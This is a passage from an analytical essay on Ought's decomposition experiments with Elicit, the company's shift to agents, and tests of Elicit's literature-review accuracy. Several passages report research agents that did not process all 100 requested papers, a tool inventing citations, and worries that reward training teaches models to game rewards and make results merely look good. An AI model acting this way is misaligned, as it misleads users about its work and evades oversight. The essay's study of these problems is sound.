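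The papers contained adherence information for 56 of the 135 arms, but for 51 of those Elicit's method answered that the paper didn't mention it. In all 51 cases, the paragraph it had selected did not contain the answer. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have been right for the other 79 arms and scored 59%, more than the 53% scored by Elicit's method, which Reppert and colleagues call a reasonably strong baseline. The best program's improvement, to 70%, is therefore real but smaller than it appears. The reported p-value of 0.006 is also somewhat too low, because its calculation assumes that all 135 answers are independent, and answers for arms of the same trial tend to be right or wrong together.

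The types of error also changed. The program wrongly reported that a paper didn't mention adherence in 18 cases, down from 51, but it reported adherence when the paper didn't mention it in 12 cases, up from 6. In one example of the second error, the program answered that 149 children had entered the study and that the researchers had followed each for two years. That describes the study's plan, but a hurried reader might take it to mean that no child dropped out.

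To find out how much improving the selection of paragraphs could help, the developers ran the answering step on paragraphs that people had marked as the right ones. Accuracy on adherence rose to 77%. Even perfect selection would have left nearly a quarter of the answers wrong, so the developers turned to improving the answering step.

The program's most common fault was giving the wrong amount of detail. One paper reported good compliance with a food supplement and an average daily intake of about 400 kcal, but the program left out the intake figure. Adding worked examples to the prompt, each with a question, a paragraph and an expert's answer, led the model to include it. This took the expert less work than designing a chain of steps, because they only had to do the task a few times.

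### Repairs that lowered accuracy

Pruning was one of several sensible ideas that made the program worse. The "not mentioned" score let through many irrelevant paragraphs, so the developers added a step in which the model looked at all the selected paragraphs together and kept only those it needed. On the question about experiments, selection had found 77% of the relevant paragraphs, and 14% of what it selected was relevant. After pruning, the figures were 54% and 29%. For every 100 relevant paragraphs, the program went from selecting about 550 paragraphs, 77 of them relevant, to about 186, 54 of them relevant. The answers about experiments improved slightly, but those about arms, adherence and QASPER papers got worse. The answering step could apparently ignore much of the irrelevant text, but it couldn't recover relevant paragraphs that pruning had removed.

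Another repair dealt with paragraphs that make no sense alone. A model added explanations to each one in square brackets, so that "sometimes she goes too far" became "sometimes she [Lisa] goes too far". The fair comparison is with the same program without this step. Against that baseline, the rewriting helped only with experiments, while accuracy fell from 78% to 75% for arms and from 61% to 54% for adherence. Most passages on adherence were clear already, and the additions mainly introduced noise. Reppert and colleagues report that the rewriting helped with both experiments and arms, but for arms this is true only in comparison with Elicit's original method.

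Combining pruning with worked examples for selection lowered accuracy on trial arms to 56%, almost back to where Elicit had started. On the placebo task, even the "not mentioned" score did slightly worse than Elicit's method, getting 65% of the classifications and 10% of the descriptions right.

With 50 test items, a difference of a few percentage points may be chance. The failures still matter for Ought's broader argument, because each of these steps is easy to understand and sounds like something a careful reader would do. Being able to explain why a step should help was a poor guide to whether it helped, which the developers determined by checking the final answers.

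### A test in another field

The QASPER dataset has 5,049 questions that readers asked about 1,585 papers on natural language processing, with answers from experts in the field. Reppert and colleagues sampled 100 of the questions and left out those that require a table or figure to answer. They reused the methods that had worked for clinical trials, and the best one raised accuracy from 38% to 69%.

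This is the most convincing of the three results. The developers had compared seven versions of the program on the participant-flow test set, and the best of seven usually owes something to luck. For QASPER, they already expected a particular version to do best. It did, and the methods ranked in the same order as before. The developers adapted the program only by taking the worked examples from other QASPER questions, so a developer who moves to a new field would still need some answers from experts there.

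### What produced the improvement

Most of the gain from decomposition came from getting the right text to a model that could not take in a whole paper. In the placebo study, the successful branch read every paragraph. In the other tasks, better text selection added between 8 and 23 percentage points. Reppert and colleagues wrote that their decompositions mostly helped the model use long texts, and that only some applied several lines of reasoning to a question. They also described nearly all existing decompositions, including their own, as fairly simple, even those that made hundreds of model calls.

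Worked examples added another 8 to 15 points, but this gain has little to do with decomposition. The examples show a model what kind of answer people want, and would probably also help a model given the whole paper at once.

Later models could take in more text at once, which made selecting passages less necessary. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 more recent models on questions that require finding evidence in long texts, including QASPER questions with the right paper hidden among ten others. It found that searching for passages by similarity often turns up one relevant passage but misses others that the answer also needs, and that passages cut from a paper lose the information about which paper they came from. Models that receive the full text avoid both problems. The result supports Ought's diagnosis that selection was the weak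 step, but when a paper fits into the prompt, the remedy is now to skip that step.

A reader may still be able to check an answer without it. Banerjee and colleagues had the models cite the lines that supported each answer, and counted an answer as fully correct only if its citations were also right. A reader can check these citations much as an Elicit user could check the selected paragraph. But a citation shows where the support is, and the model might have reached its answer in some other way.

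### No rival trained on the whole task

Ought's larger claim was that systems made of supervised steps could compete with systems trained end to end. None of the three studies tested this. Two compared decompositions only with simpler decompositions. The placebo study also tested the single long prompt, but ran it on text-davinci-002, which had not been trained for this task. That model could take in only 4,096 tokens, so it could not use any description of the placebo that came later in the paper.

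A suitable competing model already existed for QASPER. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021), which introduced the collection, describes a model that takes in 16,000 tokens, enough for 99% of the papers in full, and learns to produce the answer directly. Ainslie, Lei and colleagues published better models of this type in *CoLT5* (2023), two months after Ought's paper. They found that half of the QASPER inputs were longer than 5,472 tokens, which gives an idea of how much a 4,096-token limit cut off.

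The largest of these models, trained on QASPER, reached an F₁ score of 53.9, while Ought's best program scored 32. F₁ measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the expert's answer, from 0 to 100. The comparison isn't fair to Ought, because the scores come from different sets of questions and a trained model learns to phrase its answers as the experts do, which F₁ rewards. An answer of "true" scores zero if the expert wrote "yes". Reppert and colleagues considered such answers correct and did not try to raise F₁, so their program might do much better if people graded both systems for meaning. Nobody knows which system would have won, though it would have been fairly easy to run a trained model on the same 100 questions and have the same people grade the answers.

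### Developers who already had the answers

In all three studies the developers had the right answers, which they would not have for long-range forecasts or policy questions. In the two studies of clinical trials, getting reliable answers took three people, even though the facts were printed in the papers. Two contractors answered each question separately, and an experienced Ought worker then decided the final answer, usually after making substantial changes. The developers also corrected errors they found in these answers during the evaluation.

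The developers used the answers at several points in the workflow. They used them to find the runs that had failed, and so to choose which traces to read. The experiment with perfect selection also needed answers, since someone had to have marked the right paragraphs. Finally, the developers used the answers to identify steps that sounded helpful but weren't. The held-out test papers guard against a program that works only on the papers its developers studied, but they don't show how well the workflow would do if nobody could score the results.

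The traces suggest that some mistakes would be easy to catch in that situation and others very hard. Anyone who reads that the placebo came in an identical bottle, and then that participants could tell it apart from the drug, can see the contradiction without knowing how the trial was run. But in the most common failure, the program didn't find the paragraph containing the answer. The trace might then show a passage about the trial's results, followed by the reply that the passage doesn't mention adherence. The reply is true, and both steps look sound. To find the mistake, a checker has to suspect that the answer is elsewhere and search the paper, which is the work the program was supposed to save. All 14 classification errors in the placebo study and all 51 missed answers on adherence involved this failure.

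Ought could have run a direct test with the same materials. It could have given one group of developers the traces and the right answers and another group only the traces, then compared the programs each group produced after a week. If the second group had done nearly as well, that would have been good evidence that people can supervise steps when results are unavailable.

Language models have since taken over parts of the diagnosis and repair, as Reppert and colleagues had hoped. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method in which a model reads the execution traces of a program with several parts, works out which part caused a bad result, and rewrites that part's prompt. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) describes a similar procedure that takes the parts in turn and gives the model the failed inputs, the relevant section of the trace and the current prompt. The prompts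 remain in plain language, so a person can still read what each part is supposed to do. But GEPA keeps a new version when it scores better than the one it came from, so it too needs a way to score results.

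## How Elicit changed as models improved, and which commitments it kept

Elicit separated from Ought in September 2023, eight months after Reppert and colleagues published their experiments. Ought sold its intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, also called Elicit, and most of the staff moved there. Over the next three years, the product grew from a table of papers into an agent that plans its own research. Elicit kept some of the commitments Ought had made in 2022 and changed others.

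### From a lab to a company

Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, three directors with no financial interest in the new company, decided on the sale. Ought's board thought the best way to pursue the mission was through a company, which could raise money and grow. Ought also received a stake in the company, and the board considered the deal prudent for the non-profit on financial grounds alone. The directors expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, and perhaps to resume its work if Elicit made a profit for its investors. Ought now had few people left to develop its general case for process-based machine learning.

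Elicit started with a $9 million funding round, about as much as Ought had received in grants over four years. The venture fund Fifty Years led the round. Individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

The company at first described its purpose much as Ought had. In October 2023, Elicit promised process-based systems in the exact words of Ought's 2022 definition. It wanted its example to teach users that they could demand transparency and companies how to provide it, and it wanted the labs that train the largest models to support them.

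Byun didn't expect the mission to conflict with making money. In an April 2024 Latent Space interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, she argued that Elicit would earn nothing if it did not help people discover the truth. That is true only if customers can tell whether Elicit is helping them do so. Ought had argued that people often reward what merely seems good, and someone who buys literature reviews can make that mistake as easily as someone who rates search results.

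### Notebooks and longer prompts

In its first years the company still trained some steps the way Ought had recommended. In early 2023 an intern had written a "constitution" for one-sentence summaries of abstracts, which listed qualities such as being concise and containing nothing the abstract doesn't support. A model trained on this list gave the feedback for reinforcement learning, which tuned an open-source model to write better summaries. This was step supervision by a model, since the reward came from judging the summary against its abstract and did not depend on whether users liked the finished review.

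In March 2024 Elicit introduced notebooks, in which the user chose the steps. A researcher could add a search, then a table of extracted data, then a list of concepts, and see the result of each before adding the next. Stuhlmüller contrasted this with a chat, where each exchange tends to be a one-off. He wanted researchers to be able to debug a process on a few papers and then run it on 10,000. Users could also see and rewrite the prompts behind more than 30 ready-made columns.

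This was the company's fourth attempt at such a tool. The first, in 2021, was much closer to factored cognition. GPT-3 brainstormed research questions, and users could have it split each one into a tree of subquestions. Byun recalled that "it didn't work and it was kind of overwhelming." The later version succeeded with larger, more familiar steps borrowed from the notebooks that data scientists use.

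Stuhlmüller already expected models to take over choosing the steps. He told Latent Space that the human is the agent in a notebook, but that a model could learn to predict which step the user would add next. Once the model was right 99.9% of the time, he said, Elicit might as well run the step without waiting for the user.

By then models could also take whole papers as input. Byun said this had shifted the company's focus "from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation", which is close to the position Ought had held in 2019. When the model gets the whole paper, Elicit has to look for the supporting passage afterwards, whereas the source is already known if a program picks one passage and the model answers from it. Stuhlmüller said the newer arrangement is easier to maintain, because a developer can swap in a better model, but harder to debug. If a new model misses a fact that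 the old one found, there is no separate step to repair.

He suggested removing a passage and asking the question again. Suppose Elicit answers that a trial had 212 participants and highlights a sentence with that number. If the answer stays the same without the sentence, it may have come from somewhere else, such as the model's memory. But papers often state such a number twice, and then removing just one of the sentences doesn't change the answer, even if the model relied on the paper. The test is also expensive because every passage takes another call.

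Elicit also had a cheaper check, in which a second model sometimes estimated its confidence in an answer. Elicit flagged doubtful cells so that users would check those first. Users could click on any answer to see its supporting text.

### Systematic Review and Reports

In early 2025 Elicit released two products that use the same machinery but differ greatly in how much the user has to do. Systematic Review follows the established procedure for such reviews, with its stages in a fixed order. As Elicit describes it, the user sets up the review, gathers papers, screens them, extracts data and receives a report. Within each stage, the user decides what qualifies. In its guide to an earlier version, Elicit recommends trying the criteria on a small random set of papers first. If the criterion "adults only" excludes a trial that admitted 17-year-olds, the user can relax it before Elicit applies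 it to a thousand papers.

The company has since made these stages easier to check. In April 2026 it added the quotations behind screening decisions and the reasons for excluding papers. Elicit says reviewers can also export the search strategies and a diagram of how many papers each stage removed.

Reports run the search, screening and extraction automatically. Elicit promised that users could "understand and edit every intermediate step". This would let users supervise the process, but they might not do so. A user who reads only a report's conclusions is judging the result, even though the steps behind it are open to inspection.

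At the end of February 2025, Elicit announced $22 million in new funding at a valuation of $100 million and said it would expand beyond academic research. By then it had more than 400,000 monthly users.

A month earlier, Elicit had argued against reinforcement learning, the method that was transforming the models it bought. Its post *Against RL* calls the method "at best an intermediate step" toward safe superintelligence and at worst a dangerous dead end, because it needs too much data, makes reasoning less readable and encourages models to game their rewards. The post illustrates the waste of data with the example of a new feature that few people use. A product team can ask whether the design was bad or nobody wanted the feature, use earlier tests to rule out some explanations, and learn a great deal from one failure. Reinforcement learning makes the same simple kind of adjustment after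 every result, whatever caused it.

The alternative would be "System 2 learning", in which a system deliberately works out what to conclude from new evidence. The post suggests that the software around a language model might learn this way while the model stays fixed. It doesn't describe a working method, and it predicts that reinforcement learning will succeed at first and fail later.

### An agent that writes its own program

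In the spring of 2025 the company began to rebuild Elicit around agents. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview with both founders on The Cognitive Revolution, Byun explained that customers who make important decisions need the software to behave predictably, but that a rigid sequence of steps wastes what newer models can do. The company designed its own programming language to solve this problem.

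A model writes a program in this language for each question. The program calls standard operations, such as screening a set of papers or extracting data from them, and ordinary software then ensures that every call runs. Byun gave the example of a process applied to 10,000 documents, where document 9,999 gets the same treatment as document 5.

Stuhlmüller explained why this matters with an informal test. He and his colleagues had asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When they asked afterwards how many papers had been analysed, models answered that they had not done all 100. He blamed training models on their results, since a reader who saw only the finished analysis would not have noticed the gap. A program that loops over all 100 papers prevents this by processing each one.

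Elicit released the first version of its research agent in December 2025 (Elicit, 2025). The agent asks clarifying questions about sources, scope and format, then plans and runs the research while the user watches which sources it consults. Unlike Systematic Review, it can use regulatory filings, press releases and the wider web. It can also follow leads its designers did not anticipate, which partly answers the old objection that whoever splits a task must know in advance which pieces matter.

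Users have less say over the steps in the agent than in Systematic Review. For example, a company may want to know whether a new cancer drug could damage the liver. In Systematic Review, a toxicologist writes the screening criteria, tries them on a pilot set, and notices that "human studies only" would exclude the animal experiments where such damage often shows up first. In the agent, a model may add that criterion itself. The program will then apply it correctly to all 10,000 papers, and the report will leave out the animal studies even though every sentence has a correct citation. The language guarantees that a step runs on every paper, but getting the right step depends on the model that wrote the program or on a user who thinks to ask about it.

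### Critics, skills and routines

In August 2026, Elicit launched a Research Agent that produces data analyses and slides as well as reports. Elicit advertised "integrated reasoning guidance and process verification", sentence-level citations, and a view of the agent's methods as it works. If a question has independent parts, such as several competing drugs, the agent can assign them to up to ten subagents at a time. Users can open each subagent's session, according to Elicit's help page.

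*BioDecisionBench*, which introduces Elicit's own test of advice on drug development, gives the best account of the separate check. One model answers, another criticizes the answer using guidance on common errors, such as treating a correlation as proof of cause, and the first then revises. Without this exchange, Elicit was no better than its competitors in preliminary results that the company did not publish in detail.

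This counts somewhat against the original argument, because the advantage on this test seems to have come from evaluating a finished answer rather than from splitting up the work. But the tasks require a judgement about a difficult decision, and a program that screens thousands of papers without skipping any would probably help more with a large literature review.

Users regained some control over the steps at the end of August. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) introduced "Skills", which let researchers write down a workflow and share it with colleagues. A toxicologist could create one that always includes animal studies, and a less experienced colleague would benefit without having to know why they are included. Elicit also supplies ready-made skills, so the steps may come from the company, the customer or the model.

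Routines followed a month later, and they can run without the user present. Annamalai (2026), in *Introducing Routines*, gives the example of an agent that looks for new evidence on a cancer therapy every Monday, updates a summary and reports what changed. The agent proposes the instructions and the schedule, and the user can edit both before starting it. Each run leaves a session the user can inspect. But users will probably give the twentieth update less attention than the first, and a mistake in one update can carry over into the next.

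On the same day, the company began turning its older tools for finding papers and extracting data into skills inside the agent. Researchers who used to pick these steps themselves can now describe the whole task. Elicit still recommends Systematic Review where academic literature and a fixed, documented procedure are enough.

### The 2022 commitments compared

In April 2026 Elicit sent its investors an update that shows which of Ought's ideas it still considered its own. *What's going on in AI?* (2026) describes the company's technical strategy as turning tasks that are hard to verify into tasks that are easy to verify. It mentions methods including task decomposition, process supervision, consistency checks and "factored verification", which splits the checking of a claim into parts.

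The table compares commitments and plans from 2022 with later documents. "No longer mentioned" means that the company's publications no longer mention an item, though the company may still be working on it.

| In 2022 | Status | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable steps | Changed | Designers still fix the stages of Systematic Review, but Elicit announced in December 2025 that its agent turns each request into a program |
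| Separate evaluation of steps | Kept | In May 2026 Elicit published separate results for search, screening and extraction |
| No end-to-end training of the system | Changed | Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026 that the models Elicit builds on are all trained on outcomes |
| Automatic decomposition | Kept | The December 2025 agent does this for users |
| Debate between AI systems | No longer mentioned | Elicit left it out of the methods it named in April 2026 |
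| Verifier models | Kept | In August 2026 Elicit described a second model that criticizes answers |
| Workflows built by users | Kept | Notebooks offered a version in March 2024, and Mohanty and Annamalai announced shared skills in August 2026 |
| Alignment as a stated purpose | Changed | Elicit promised in October 2023 to pioneer process supervision; the April 2026 update emphasizes better decisions |

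There is no clear evidence that Elicit trains its whole agent on a single score. Stuhlmüller said that the company was not trying to post-train a model for hard-to-verify work, and that it now finetuned models mainly to make them efficient at scale. In that narrow sense, Elicit has kept the commitment to avoid end-to-end training. But Ought wanted to avoid such training so that no part of the system would learn to make results merely look good, and the models inside Elicit's steps may have learned to do this when their developers trained them.

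Elicit (2026) complicated this by writing in its update log that models "are trained on BioDecisionBench". Its longer account of the benchmark describes only testing and the exchange with a critic. If the log were right, Elicit would be training models on scores for finished advice. The log is more likely to be loosely worded, given what Stuhlmüller had said less than two months earlier.

Elicit may have kept a weaker form of debate. Its critic objects to an answer, which is part of what an opponent does in debate. But the model that wrote the answer decides what to do about the objections, whereas in debate a person decides who is right.

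Alignment is still part of the company's reasoning, but its role has changed. The April 2026 update lists existential risk from misaligned AI among the dangers society is not on track to address. Elicit's role in reducing such dangers is to help companies and governments reason better while AI develops. In 2022 Ought also wanted the product to show other developers how to build safe systems. The update doesn't repeat that aim, and neither do the product announcements of December 2025 and August 2026, though these are written for customers and would be an odd place for it. The 2023 post on AI safety was still listed on Elicit's blog in 2026.

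Ought hoped Elicit would influence large labs, but any influence has been modest at most. Stuhlmüller thought the labs graded finished answers in detail but put little work into evaluating the process behind them, though he called this speculation. He noted that Anthropic had recently released a workflow feature with properties similar to Elicit's, but did not suggest that Elicit had inspired it.

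### Likely causes

Longer context windows are the best-documented cause of these changes, since Byun connected them directly to the move from splitting tasks to splitting evaluation. She also said in 2026 that ICE, Ought's tool for inspecting execution traces, had taught her that going through everything a model did from the first step to the last "doesn't really scale". If a program makes 10,000 calls and a person needs one minute to check each, the job takes about four working weeks. Byun preferred to test the conclusions in other ways, such as changing an assumption and seeing whether the answer changes as much as it should.

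Stuhlmüller hoped that AI systems could provide a "certificate" with each answer as evidence that the right reasoning took place, even if nobody watched it. Mathematical proofs do this well, but most subjects have nothing comparable. He also trusted a record of what a model did more than its written thoughts. If a model never opened a paper's methods section, its verdict on the methods is suspect, however sensible its explanation sounds.

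He joked that Ought had been "young and naive" when it insisted on correct answers for the right reasons, but he still defended the idea, with a better argument than in 2022. When someone asks whether any paper refutes a claim, the model can show the paper if there is one, but if there isn't, the only evidence is that the model searched in a way that would have found it. The process therefore matters even for a question about the present, where nobody has to wait 30 years for a result.

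Elicit probably stopped relying on models it had trained for single steps mainly because other companies had stronger ones, although neither founder put it quite this way. Elicit had 12 employees in 2024 and could hardly have trained a rival to Claude or GPT. Keeping the steps separate still helps it use such models. Stuhlmüller said that one model might extract data more accurately while another made more claims that the evidence directly supported, so Elicit could choose a different one for each job.

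This division of work is also cheaper. Stuhlmüller described a capable model that plans the work and hands simpler tasks to smaller, cheaper models. Users make a similar choice when they pick one of the agent's five effort levels. At higher levels, the agent reads more and checks its own reasoning more. The cheapest plan includes only the lowest level. Ought had treated checking as part of what makes a system safe, and in Elicit the amount of checking now depends partly on what a customer pays.

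Elicit's customers seem to have preserved part of Ought's original idea while changing its purpose. By June 2026 Elicit worked with seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies. A firm comparing thousands of possible drug targets has a commercial reason to insist that each one is evaluated the same way. This probably explains why Elicit kept consistent, traceable steps but did not turn debate into a product. Such firms have much less reason to care whether Elicit is a good model for building superintelligence.

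Elicit's best market, health economics, also fits uneasily with Ought's wish to advance reasoning ahead of persuasion. Drug companies in this market estimate whether a treatment is worth its price. Elicit told its investors that this work is "significantly about persuasion", because the companies have to convince authorities. Its remedy is to help regulators too, so that both sides have to reason better. This could work if regulators buy comparable tools, but in the same update Elicit listed government among the areas it still had to expand into.

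The effect of investors is harder to establish. A company that has raised $31 million needs to grow, which presumably encouraged Elicit's move from academics to drug companies. The founders don't mention pressure from investors to drop a commitment in any of their explanations, and some of the first investors had a background in AI alignment.

The newest research shifts from making a model's steps readable to making its knowledge readable. Stuhlmüller complained that models change their answers too easily. A model might estimate a 30% chance that a clinical trial fails, then raise the estimate as soon as someone mentions the average failure rate, which it could have considered from the start. A clear record of its steps wouldn't fix this, because the model has no stable view behind its answers.

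He wants Elicit to build such a view outside the model, in diagrams, spreadsheets and notes that people can inspect and that change as new papers arrive. If a patient asked about two treatments, both answers would draw on the same account of the disease, so they could not contradict each other. Keeping the different representations consistent is difficult, since a diagram of how a drug works and a table of trial results may support opposite conclusions. In June 2026 Stuhlmüller called this an ongoing research project and was careful not to claim the company had solved it.

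## How accurate Elicit has proved in tests

People who review literature can miss papers when they search, reject good ones when they screen, misread the ones they keep, or misreport them in the summary. Elicit does these four jobs in separate steps, so researchers can test each one. Most independent tests used versions from 2024 and early 2025, before Elicit released its research agent.

### Searching

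The most informative test of Elicit's searching is Lau and Golder's *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (2025). In February and March 2025, they entered the questions from four finished reviews into Elicit's Systematic Review feature. For each question, Elicit retrieved the 500 papers it ranked most relevant, then screened them against criteria that Lau and Golder had adjusted to match the original review.

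| Review | Studies in the original | Not among Elicit's 500 | Found, then screened out | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 31 | 11 | 14 |
| Physical activity programmes | 50 | 27 | 11 | 12 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 12 | 4 | 32 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 195 | 91 | 34 | 70 |

The search alone missed 47% of the studies. Semantic Scholar, the database behind Elicit's search, contained 76 of the 91 missing studies, so the main problem was probably the ranking. Ranking was also the least readable step of Elicit in 2022. A reviewer who looks through the 500 papers sees no sign that another 31 should be among them.

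Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed. With these included, Elicit found and kept an average of 39.5% of the relevant studies (its sensitivity), compared with 94.5% for the original searches. The 94.5% is too high, because the only missed studies counted against the original searches were those that Elicit found.

Lau and Golder also report much higher precision (the share of results that were relevant) for Elicit, but they measured it after Elicit had screened its results. It averaged 41.8%, against 7.55% for the original searches before any screening. Before screening, only about 5.8% of Elicit's results were known to be relevant, slightly below the original searches' average.

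Two other papers from 2025 tested much older versions of Elicit, so their results are out of date. Elicit found 26 of the 106 studies in four glaucoma reviews when Meliante, Coco and colleagues searched in February 2023 (*Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method*, 2025). Lau and Golder report that an April 2023 search by Bernard, Sagawa and colleagues found 3 of 17 studies (*Using artificial intelligence for systematic review*, 2025).

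Repeating a search can also change the results. *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews* (Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) cites two case studies that found limits to the repeatability of Elicit's searching and screening. Elicit acknowledges that its semantic search, which matches meanings, is less transparent and reproducible than a keyword search, and it now offers both.

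The company's own figures are much better. In May 2026 Elicit reported that a single semantic search retrieved 95% of the studies in 888 Cochrane reviews. The search may well have improved a lot in a year, but the tests aren't directly comparable. Elicit can now gather up to 40,000 papers for a review, and the announcement omits how many results a reviewer would have to screen to find that 95%.

Elicit's other search test uses BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions for which experts have listed enough papers to support an answer. One question, on whether astronauts have a higher risk of cancer, has two such papers, so a search that finds one of them scores 50%. *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026), a company evaluation from August 2026, reported that Elicit's average recall (another word for sensitivity) was 60.3% in the first 50 results across 5,486 questions. The next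 system, Exa, scored 40.3%.

Exa was also the only web search competitor that returned enough results to compare at 50. At ten results, Elicit's lead over Perplexity was much smaller, 39.1% to 35.7%. Elicit had run the same test against academic search systems in July. Its closest competitor at 50 results was a keyword search of OpenAlex, which scored 47.4%. Even with 200 results, Elicit missed 29% of the experts' papers on average. That may be good enough for an agent that needs some strong evidence quickly, but not for a systematic review.

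In an independent cardiology test, ChatGPT-5, a general-purpose model, did better than Elicit, two other AI tools and the medical database PubMed. Three specialists rated the references without knowing which tool had found them, according to the abstract of *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026). They judged 90% of ChatGPT-5's references relevant, and it found 60% of the references they considered essential. But it invented citations when the researchers asked for long lists on emerging topics. The test covered only four topics.

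### Screening

In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit kept 70 (67%) of the 104 original studies its search had found. Mistakes at this stage are easier to trace than papers the search missed, because Elicit shows a spreadsheet with a column for each criterion. It rejected some studies of physical activity because it could not confirm the publication year or whether they took place in the UK. It also accepted nine papers from before 2015, although the criteria excluded them. One study of breast reconstruction met every criterion but was rejected because it scored 4.8 and Elicit had set the cut-off at more than that.

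A reviewer can override any of these decisions but first has to find the wrong ones. In the breast reconstruction review, Elicit rejected 455 of the 500 papers, including eight it should have kept. Catching all eight would mean checking most of the rejected papers.

Elicit tested the same product in March 2025 and found that it kept 93.6% of the relevant papers from 58 published reviews. One possible reason for the gap is that Elicit wrote its own criteria from each review's main question, while Lau and Golder matched theirs to those of the original reviews, which may have required details that abstracts often omit. The product rejected one fertility study partly because the study didn't explicitly report live births. A cautious human screener would usually read the full paper before deciding.

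In the company's test, Elicit also rejected 62.8% of the irrelevant papers (its specificity). By May 2026 the company reported 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity for abstracts, compared with 98% and 69% for pairs of human reviewers. At those rates, if 50 of 5,000 abstracts were relevant, Elicit would keep about 48 of them and 347 irrelevant ones, while a human pair would keep 49 and about 1,535. Elicit would save a lot of reading but perhaps miss one more relevant study.

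These figures come from a company evaluation that covered 994 Cochrane reviews. Because such reviews are public, some of them may have been in the models' training data. Lau and Golder chose very recent reviews to avoid this problem.

### Data extraction

Elicit has done better at extracting data from papers that a reviewer has already chosen. Lagisz and colleagues took 16 papers from each of seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. For each review, they refined their instructions to Elicit on eight papers, with up to five attempts per question, and tested the final instructions on the other eight. On the first set of papers, 70 of the 90 questions met the target of at least seven right answers out of eight. Only 48 of those 70 also met the target on the second set.

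Elicit's overall accuracy on the new papers was 86.6%. At that rate, a table covering 50 papers and ten questions would have about 67 wrong cells. For a subset of 208 answers, Elicit disagreed with the reference data 10.6% of the time, while two people extracting the same data disagreed with each other 1.9% of the time.

In May 2025, Elicit made its "high accuracy" mode the default for all users. When the researchers repeated the test in June, accuracy had dropped to 82.1%. The drop may be due to chance (p = 0.053), and the researchers had tuned their instructions to the earlier version. But 60 answers that had been right were now wrong, and 26 that had been wrong were now right. A team that validates its instructions before such an update can't assume the instructions still work afterwards.

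Elicit's accuracy also depends on the kind of information it extracts. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared 140 extractions that Elicit made from 20 randomized trials in August and September 2024 with summaries by trained reviewers. Only 4.3% of Elicit's answers deviated from the human ones, but another 45.7% lacked something important. For the effects of the treatment, 19 of 20 answers were incomplete. Ought had anticipated this problem in 2022 with its example of a paper that reports 12 effects. Bianchi and colleagues caution that the human summaries may have emphasized different things.

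Elicit's later figures don't settle whether it has fixed this weakness. In May 2026 Elicit reported 96% accuracy for methods, participants and interventions, a list that doesn't include results. It also cited a randomized trial, published as a preprint, in which its rate of invented data was 1.0% across 5,100 data points, the same as for experienced reviewers. A low rate of invention is valuable, but an answer could leave out half the effects without raising that rate.

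### Written summaries

Elicit ran the main test of its written reports itself. In March 2025 it paid 17 researchers with doctorates to compare its reports with those of other tools on questions from the researchers' own fields. They gave Elicit 7.3 out of 10 for overall quality and ChatGPT's deep research 6.1. They also checked the five most important claims in each report, giving a full point for a correct claim and half a point for one with minor errors. Elicit's score of 4.3 out of 5 was not meaningfully different from ChatGPT's 4.2.

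The evaluators had seen several versions of Elicit's reports, which may have influenced them. They also checked only the main claims, and Elicit expected its advantage to be in the many minor ones.

There is little independent evidence of Elicit's accuracy. In *AI "Deep Research" Tools Reviewed*, Constantin ran one prompt through Elicit, PaperQA and the deep research tools of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, which isn't enough to establish which tool is more accurate. Constantin found the general-purpose tools useful and fast, but they typically stopped at 40 sources and couldn't replace a thorough manual review.

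### Whether users catch the mistakes

When Lagisz and colleagues found a mismatch, they used Elicit's supporting quotations and explanations to work out the cause. In several cases, Elicit had taken a mention of ethics approval as evidence that the researchers had registered a study protocol. A reader can see that such a quotation doesn't support the answer. The checks also revealed eight mistakes in the human data.

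But the researchers had reference answers, as Ought's developers did in 2023, so they knew where to look. Elicit also missed most of the papers' funding statements, and quotations help little with such omissions.

When a second user ran the same extraction, 90% of the values matched, but only 46% of the quotations and 30% of the explanations did. Some of these differences are harmless, since a paper may state a fact twice and a model can word the same reason differently. Still, two users who get the same answer may see different evidence for it.

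Some teams check everything Elicit extracts. For the systematic review *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, one of three reviewers went over each extraction. Other users may check less. The company's evaluators liked having the exact passages Elicit cites, but they didn't rate its citations as clearly better than those of rivals that cite whole papers.

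None of these studies measured whether passage-level citations or visible steps lead users to find more mistakes. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) compared AI-assisted with human-only extraction within real reviews, and the people who judged the data didn't know which method had produced them. Researchers could run a similar trial in which only some reviewers see Elicit's quotations.

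### Accuracy and the case for separate steps

These accuracy tests can't show whether splitting the work into steps helped, and neither could the user trial that Ought proposed in 2022. Accuracy also depends on the underlying model. In December 2025, Elicit reported that Claude Opus 4.5 extracted data better than three other leading models and wrote reports with fewer invented facts. To isolate the effect of separate steps, researchers would have to test the same model on the same papers with and without those steps.

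*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on 30 papers in July 2024. Elicit found 92% of the relevant data and ChatGPT 89%. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 5 points in ChatGPT's favour to 12 in Elicit's, so the test doesn't establish which tool finds more. The two tools made the same mistake only once. ChatGPT's errors came mostly from running text and Elicit's from tables, so each could help to check the other.

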